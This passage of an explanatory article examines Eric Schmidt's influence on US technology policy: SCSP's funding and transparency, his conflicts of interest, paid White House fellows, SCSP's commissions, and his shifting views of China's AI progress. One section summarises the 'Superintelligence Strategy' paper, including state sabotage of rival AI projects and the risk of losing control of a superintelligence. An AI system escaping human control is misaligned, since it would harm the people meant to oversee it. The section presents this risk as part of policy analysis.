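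SCSP is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which Winters identified as its source of money. The fund is a private foundation, a tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. This legal form makes it harder to change laws, because private foundations pay a heavy tax on money they spend on lobbying. They can still publish non-partisan analysis and advise a congressional committee that asks them in writing. The commission's staff, by contrast, had been free to draft and promote bills.

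A private foundation must make its annual tax return public. The return lists its grants, investments, large donors and officers' pay, so it can be used to confirm who pays for SCSP. It does not show which officials SCSP's staff meet or what the staff tell those officials. The fund also pays for other work, so its total spending does not show SCSP's budget.

| | AI commission | China Strategy Group | SCSP |
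|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Congress, initially $10 million from the Pentagon's budget | No known budget | The Schmidts' foundation |
| Records on request | Yes, under FOIA | No | No |
| Open meetings | Yes, under FACA | No | No |
| Reports | The law required publication, apart from classified material | Private until the leak | Published by choice |
| Financial disclosure | Commissioners' ethics forms, filed with the government | None | The foundation's tax return |

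The commission was by far the most open of the three on paper, but the public still could not see what Schmidt, its chairman, owned. EPIC found that his ethics form was 38 pages, while such forms are usually a dozen at most. According to Winters, the government withheld the whole form from the records it released.

### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt openly acknowledged his connection to Google. At a commission conference in 2019, he moderated a panel with the head of the Pentagon's AI centre and a senior Google executive. He joked that he worked "with, and for, both of them" and said he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest. Northrop reported that he still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock in 2022.

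Schmidt's smaller holdings drew more criticism. He invested in Abacus.AI, a start-up, and sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the armed forces and received a $1.5 million Air Force contract in 2021. In 2022 he became chairman of SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that Alphabet spun off. Critics often include this role, but the commission had already closed, so it is relevant to his work at SCSP and not to how he ran the commission.

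In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, about press reports on Schmidt's AI investments. Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies, according to her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022). Some companies he had invested in had won multimillion-dollar Pentagon contracts. Warren argued that he stood to gain from the commission's proposal to raise federal spending on AI research. The Senate's version of the defence act had already added $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.

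The $2 billion includes money from Schmidt's partners, so it overstates his own stake. Warren's letter describes an incentive and an appearance of influence, but it does not show that Schmidt steered money to any company. Northrop found no evidence that the companies he invested in had received special treatment from the government.

In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, accused Schmidt of pursuing business ties with Chinese AI while warning Americans about it. The group cited a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019. The investment seems inconsistent with his speeches, but it also complicates the theory that he was talking up the Chinese threat for profit, since an investor in Chinese AI could lose money from the restrictions that his commission recommended.

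Schmidt's spokesperson told Northrop that Schmidt had "answered the call to serve" from three presidents and had followed all the conflict-of-interest rules. An SCSP spokesperson said the commissioners had generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts, and would withdraw from a discussion if they thought they had a conflict.

Withdrawing from a decision can resolve a conflict of interest over a single contract, but it does not help much with a proposal to multiply federal spending on AI, because almost every AI investor could benefit and the chairman could hardly sit out the commission's main recommendation. Bateman, the Carnegie analyst, told Northrop that the government needed careful rules but should not drive away people like Schmidt. John Davisson of EPIC thought that one person with "a vested interest" controlled too much of federal AI policy.

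Publishing the ethics forms would have partly satisfied both men. Warren had proposed a law requiring agencies to post ethics and recusal information for members of their advisory committees. With that information, outsiders could at least have compared Schmidt's holdings with the commission's proposals.

Critics also questioned his motives. In 2022 Schmidt told Axios that antitrust was a domestic issue and that "the real issue" was competing with China, an argument that also favours large companies such as Google. Gary Rieschel, who had been in the China Strategy Group, told Northrop that Schmidt was "100 percent sincere", which may well be true, but conflict-of-interest rules apply regardless of sincerity.

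### Salaries in the White House science office

In March 2022 Politico reported that more than a dozen people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had past or present ties to Schmidt. Schmidt Futures was indirectly paying two of them. Rachel Wallace, the office's former general counsel, had filed a formal complaint. According to The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House*, she told Politico that she and other lawyers there worried about the influence Schmidt Futures had "through these individuals". The White House said the relationship was not unusual.

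The payments relied on a law that lets outsiders work temporarily for a federal agency while another employer pays them. Grassley (2023) wrote in a letter to the science office that Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company and reportedly could not fund such posts directly. Schmidt Futures gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, which placed fellows in government and paid them. One fellow, Marc Aidinoff, held his fellowship for six weeks, until he became the science office's acting chief of staff.

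Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) called the allegation of undue influence unsubstantiated. It said Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the fund and had no control over whom the fund supported or what policies they worked on. It added that the science office had used pooled charitable money for more than 25 years. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Politico article from Thursday December 22, 2022* put Schmidt Futures' share of the fund at under 30%.

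In August 2021, an official wrote in an internal White House email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, according to Politico reporting that Grassley cited. The email makes the arrangement look less arm's-length. Schmidt Futures may have had no formal say over the appointment, but at least some officials knew they were relying on its money. That could make them reluctant to offend Schmidt even if he never asked for anything.

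In December 2022 Politico raised its count to more than two dozen officials across the administration whose salaries Schmidt was helping to fund. The next month Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, asked the science office for its agreements with these fellows and its communications with Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Futures had already responded that the first article contained no example of its staff making a policy decision. This fairly answers the charge that Schmidt was running the office, but Wallace had complained about influence, which is much harder to document.

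## The Project's work and the fate of the earlier proposals, 2022 to 2026

SCSP advised the government from outside while reporters were counting the officials whose salaries Schmidt helped to pay. It published its first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, on 12 September 2022. Robert Work opened the press briefing alone because Schmidt was on a plane after a secret trip to Ukraine, according to the Project for Media and National Security's transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022).

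SCSP argued in the report that the years from 2025 to 2030 would decide the technology contest with China, and that the United States had to organise itself by the middle of the decade to be ahead at the end of it. The end date matches that of the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A deadline helps to get officials' attention, but this one is hard to test, since a country can lead in chips and trail in batteries, and both positions can reverse after 2030. In October 2026 SCSP was still calling 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future".

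### Reports, memos and an annual fair

With a permanent staff, SCSP could make its case on robotics repeatedly, rather than once as in a leaked memo. It held a summit on AI and robotics in October 2024, which partly led to a policy memo, one of its directors told The Robot Report. SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* then compared the United States and China, giving China a decisive lead in manufacturing robotics and the United States a narrow lead in innovation. In March 2026 SCSP set up a robotics commission, whose final report is due in March 2027.

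SCSP also gives Schmidt a platform. He appeared as its chair at a House hearing in March 2023, according to his witness biography, *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023).

The staff still work in the six panels they started with, but they cover much more than AI. Their publications of 2025 and 2026 deal with Chinese electric cars, fusion supply chains, commercial space companies, espionage and a technology agreement with India. They also worked with Gallup to survey American attitudes to AI.

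SCSP wrote a set of memos for the incoming Trump administration and adapted its language to the new readers. The foreign policy paper, *Memos to the President*, called for an "Allies+Maximum Pressure" campaign against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It proposed a package of American broadband, training and loans to compete with the cheap digital infrastructure China sells to poorer countries. It also urged the administration to resist foreign taxes on digital services and antitrust cases that single out American companies. Google would benefit from resistance to both, and Schmidt still held billions of dollars of Alphabet stock in 2022.

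SCSP's most public activity is the AI+ Expo, a free technology fair in Washington. It held the second on 2 to 4 June 2025, according to Events DC's *SCSP AI+ Expo*, and the third on 7 to 9 May 2026, according to Events DC's *AI Expo for National Competitiveness*. It expected 20,000 people in 2026. SCSP's *Schedule at a Glance* for that year lists the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the acting labour secretary, and demonstrations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Steven Feldstein, who had criticised the T-12, was also among the speakers.

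At the 2025 fair Schmidt described a system of surveillance and bomber drones that he thought would make a country almost impossible to invade by land. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to the American companies hoping to build such systems, many of which were exhibiting there. The following month his own drone company, Swift Beat, agreed to supply drones to Ukraine. He has spent a lot of time near the front and may be right about drones, but he was again recommending public spending in an industry where he had a stake.

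### The robotics and quantum commissions

SCSP announced a Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy on 5 March 2026 and a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing on 17 March. Bajraktari co-chairs each with one Republican and one Democratic senator. The robotics commission's members come from universities and from companies such as Nvidia, General Motors and Boston Dynamics. In October they published ten preliminary findings. SCSP's headline summary was that the United States leads in robotics innovation but is not on track to lead in "physical AI", meaning AI that operates machines.

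Congress did not create the robotics commission, although its name closely resembles the AI commission's. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have set up a similar official body, but it had not passed when SCSP announced its own commission, according to The Robot Report. SCSP's commission includes senators, but it does not have to open its meetings and records as an official commission normally would. EPIC's lawsuit established that requirement for the AI commission.

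The quantum commission is supposed to recommend a national strategy, but several of its members would profit from a generous one. Its 14 members include the heads of IonQ and Google Quantum AI, as well as Jack Hidary, the chief executive of SandboxAQ, which Schmidt joined as chairman in 2022. Much of the expertise in quantum computing is in companies like these, and the commission also includes the directors of two national laboratories.

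Like SCSP, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, has launched a quantum commission. If the government adopts a quantum strategy, it will be hard to tell which commission persuaded it.

### Who runs SCSP

Schmidt was still SCSP's chair in May 2026. SCSP called him chair in the caption to an event recording it posted on 13 May, as did the announcer at the event. SCSP's team page from December 2025 listed him as chair and Bajraktari as president and chief executive. Aspen Security Forum's undated biography, *Eric Schmidt*, also calls him chair.

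The doubt about whether Schmidt still chairs SCSP comes from IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese news report of 25 June that called him the former chair. The report is unreliable on SCSP, since it also called the May fair the second Expo when it was the third. Some biographies may have added to the confusion. Milken Institute's *Eric Schmidt*, for example, says only that he founded SCSP and gives his current post as chair and chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company he took over in March 2025. He could have stepped down from SCSP after May, but it has announced no successor.

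The rest of SCSP's leadership has changed little. The four advisers of 2021, Flournoy, Schadlow, Thornberry and Work, were still on the board in August 2026, according to SCSP's *Who We Are*. Of the 44 staff on that page, 12 had worked for the AI commission. SCSP also lists more than 80 current and former expert advisers. They include five former commissioners (Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore) but none of the eight known members of the China Strategy Group.

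### Five proposals and what the government did

Five ideas appeared in some form in the work of all three bodies. The government has acted on each of them to some extent, but this is weak evidence of Schmidt's influence because many others were proposing the same things. Better evidence would be a detail that only his groups had suggested, or a text they had drafted.

| Idea | AI commission | The memo | SCSP | Government action |
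|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House machinery | Technology council under the Vice President | Redesign of the executive branch | Presidential technology envoy | New posts, but no council under Biden |
| Forecasting | National technology strategy | National forecasting centre | Yearly comparisons with rivals | A small intelligence office |
| Coalition of democracies | Emerging Technology Coalition | T-12 | "New alliance structures" | Several overlapping groups |
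| Separation from China | "Targeted disentanglement" | Partial separation | Controls shared with allies | Chip controls from 2022, later loosened |
| Outside experts | Civilian technology reserve | Intelligence Reserve Corps | Contracts of two to five years | Exchanges and a small Army unit |

Biden did not create the council the commission had proposed. He put a technology team in the National Security Council, and in 2023 the State Department appointed a special envoy for critical and emerging technology. SCSP then asked Trump for an envoy who would answer to the President, and for a new under secretary to bring the State Department's technology offices together. Trump had already chosen the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. All of these posts address the commission's complaint that nobody was in charge of technology policy, but none has the Vice President's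 authority to settle disputes between departments, which was the distinctive part of the commission's proposal.

**Forecasting.** SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* recommended regular "net assessments", which compare American and foreign capabilities in a technology. Officials would brief Congress and the public on them every year. Part of the work would go to the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which the intelligence agencies had just set up and which is the nearest thing to the forecasting centre proposed in the earlier memo. Three senators, including Todd Young, introduced a bill in 2023 for a larger Office of Global Competition Analysis, but it did not pass. Young now co-chairs SCSP's quantum commission. SCSP, a private organisation, publishes its own comparisons and so does some of the work that the earlier memo proposed for a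 national centre.

**A coalition of democracies.** The Biden administration never convened the T-12. In 2021 it started a technology working group with Japan, India and Australia, and a Trade and Technology Council with the European Union. The council departed from Cohen and Fontaine's proposal, which had left the EU out. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have since joined, so membership is not limited to democracies.

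SCSP's own interest in alliances probably owes something to Martijn Rasser, its vice president for technology leadership. He used to run the technology programme at CNAS, where he led the 2020 proposal for a group of technology democracies. Fontaine, his boss there, endorsed the proposal and provides a loose link to the China Strategy Group, but Rasser had worked out the idea in public without the Strategy Group.

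SCSP's foreign policy paper also shows how hard it is to maintain such a coalition. It calls for allies to match American export controls, and a few lines later recommends "clear reciprocal consequences" for allies that tax American technology companies.

**Separation from China.** Here the government came closest to doing what Schmidt's groups proposed. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on equipment. This closely matched the commission's proposal for equipment controls that allies would share. Schmidt said in 2026 that he and his colleagues had "worked really hard" with both administrations on chip controls. But the commission reinforced a policy that had already begun, since Trump's first administration had pressed the Dutch government to hold back ASML's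 most advanced machines before the commission's final report came out.

SCSP told the incoming administration that joint action with the two allies had helped cut the value of China's chip imports by more than 15%. Chip sales fell worldwide in 2023, so the controls can explain only part of the drop in China's imports.

But Trump has since agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the best chip of its previous generation. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing estimated that it was six times better than the best chip then available in China. Around the time of Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping in May 2026, about ten Chinese companies reportedly received licences to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Counterpoint Research. Together, they could buy as many as 750,000.

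The principle of partial separation has outlasted these changes, and by 2026 it was a mainstream position, defended by people with no part in Schmidt's groups. Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Russia, argued for "selective, not total, decoupling" in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) and warned that a sharp break would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

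SCSP wanted the intelligence agencies to hire researchers for two to five years and let them keep their security clearances afterwards, so that the agencies could consult them when needed. This closely resembles the memo's Intelligence Reserve Corps. SCSP cited as a model the agencies' existing exchange programme with private companies. In June 2025 the Army went further and made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The armed forces have long used reservists for their civilian skills, so the Army did not need Schmidt to suggest this. SCSP also proposed a Digital Warfare Corps for the Pentagon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Special Competitive Studies Project*.

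### Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Wang had been in the China Strategy Group, and the paper is one of the few later projects that Schmidt did with a known member of the group.

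The three authors opposed a government crash programme to build it, which a congressional advisory body had recommended in November 2024 on the model of the Manhattan Project. They argued that the plan assumed China would not respond while the United States gained a decisive advantage. China would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, they wrote, and the project's huge data centres would be easy to find. They also warned that if the United States rushed, it might lose control of what it was building.

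They proposed deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the attempt. The rivals might start with spying, go on to corrupt the model's training or attack the data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Since each side knows the other can do this, neither should try for dominance. They thought this was already roughly the situation and wanted governments to make it more stable by stating what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They also recommended keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and producing more chips in the United States.

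SCSP's papers for Trump had taken a somewhat different line a few months earlier. The foreign policy paper urged the United States and its allies to reach artificial general intelligence before their rivals. A country can want a lead and still oppose a monopoly, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other, but a Chinese official might not see the difference. The intelligence paper came closer to the deterrence plan, recommending that American spies learn to disrupt other countries' military AI covertly.

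One serious objection is that neither side can see how far the other has got. Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or running an office chatbot. A government that guesses wrong either attacks a harmless building or misses the real project. Thom Shanker, the journalist who interviewed Schmidt at the 2026 Expo, asked him what happens to deterrence when nobody can count the other side's AI, according to a transcript of the talk, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026). Schmidt replied by discussing robot training data and drone competitions.

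Later in the interview he imagined two countries agreeing to limit their most powerful models, until one of them builds something better and breaks the agreement to get ahead. He compared this to the difficulty of holding OPEC together. He welcomed the Trump administration's interest in the subject but did not say how either country could check that the other was complying.

### Schmidt's changing estimates of China

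Schmidt has changed his mind several times about how close China is to the United States in AI. In November 2024 he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) described as a shift from his earlier view. By his own account, he thought in the spring of 2025 that China was one to two years behind. That December he warned at Harvard that a shortage of capital might cause China to fall further behind (Chang, *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*).

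In the May 2026 interview, Schmidt said that China was now within six months. According to the transcript in Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said the chip controls had appeared to work, but "it's largely beginning to not work", because Chinese engineers had found ways to build strong models on weaker chips. He was talking about DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's Ascend chips. He liked having a real competitor but disliked that China was spreading its models around the world as open source, outside American control. The remarks circulated widely in China that June.

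Six months was a reasonable estimate for DeepSeek V4, since the company put the gap at three to six months. But the model was weak evidence that the controls were failing. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that it clearly lagged behind the leading American models, and CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no sign in it that the gap was shrinking. The gap had been about seven months for some time, and Schmidt's estimate of it had changed much more than the gap had.

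His point about hardware is also only partly right. DeepSeek did adapt V4 to Huawei's chips. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that Chinese developers described those chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. To train their most advanced models, they still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they reached through partners outside China. If they go to that trouble, the shortage at home must still be hurting them. Clever software is only one way around the controls. They also have a large gap, which the United States could narrow by restricting access to data centres abroad.
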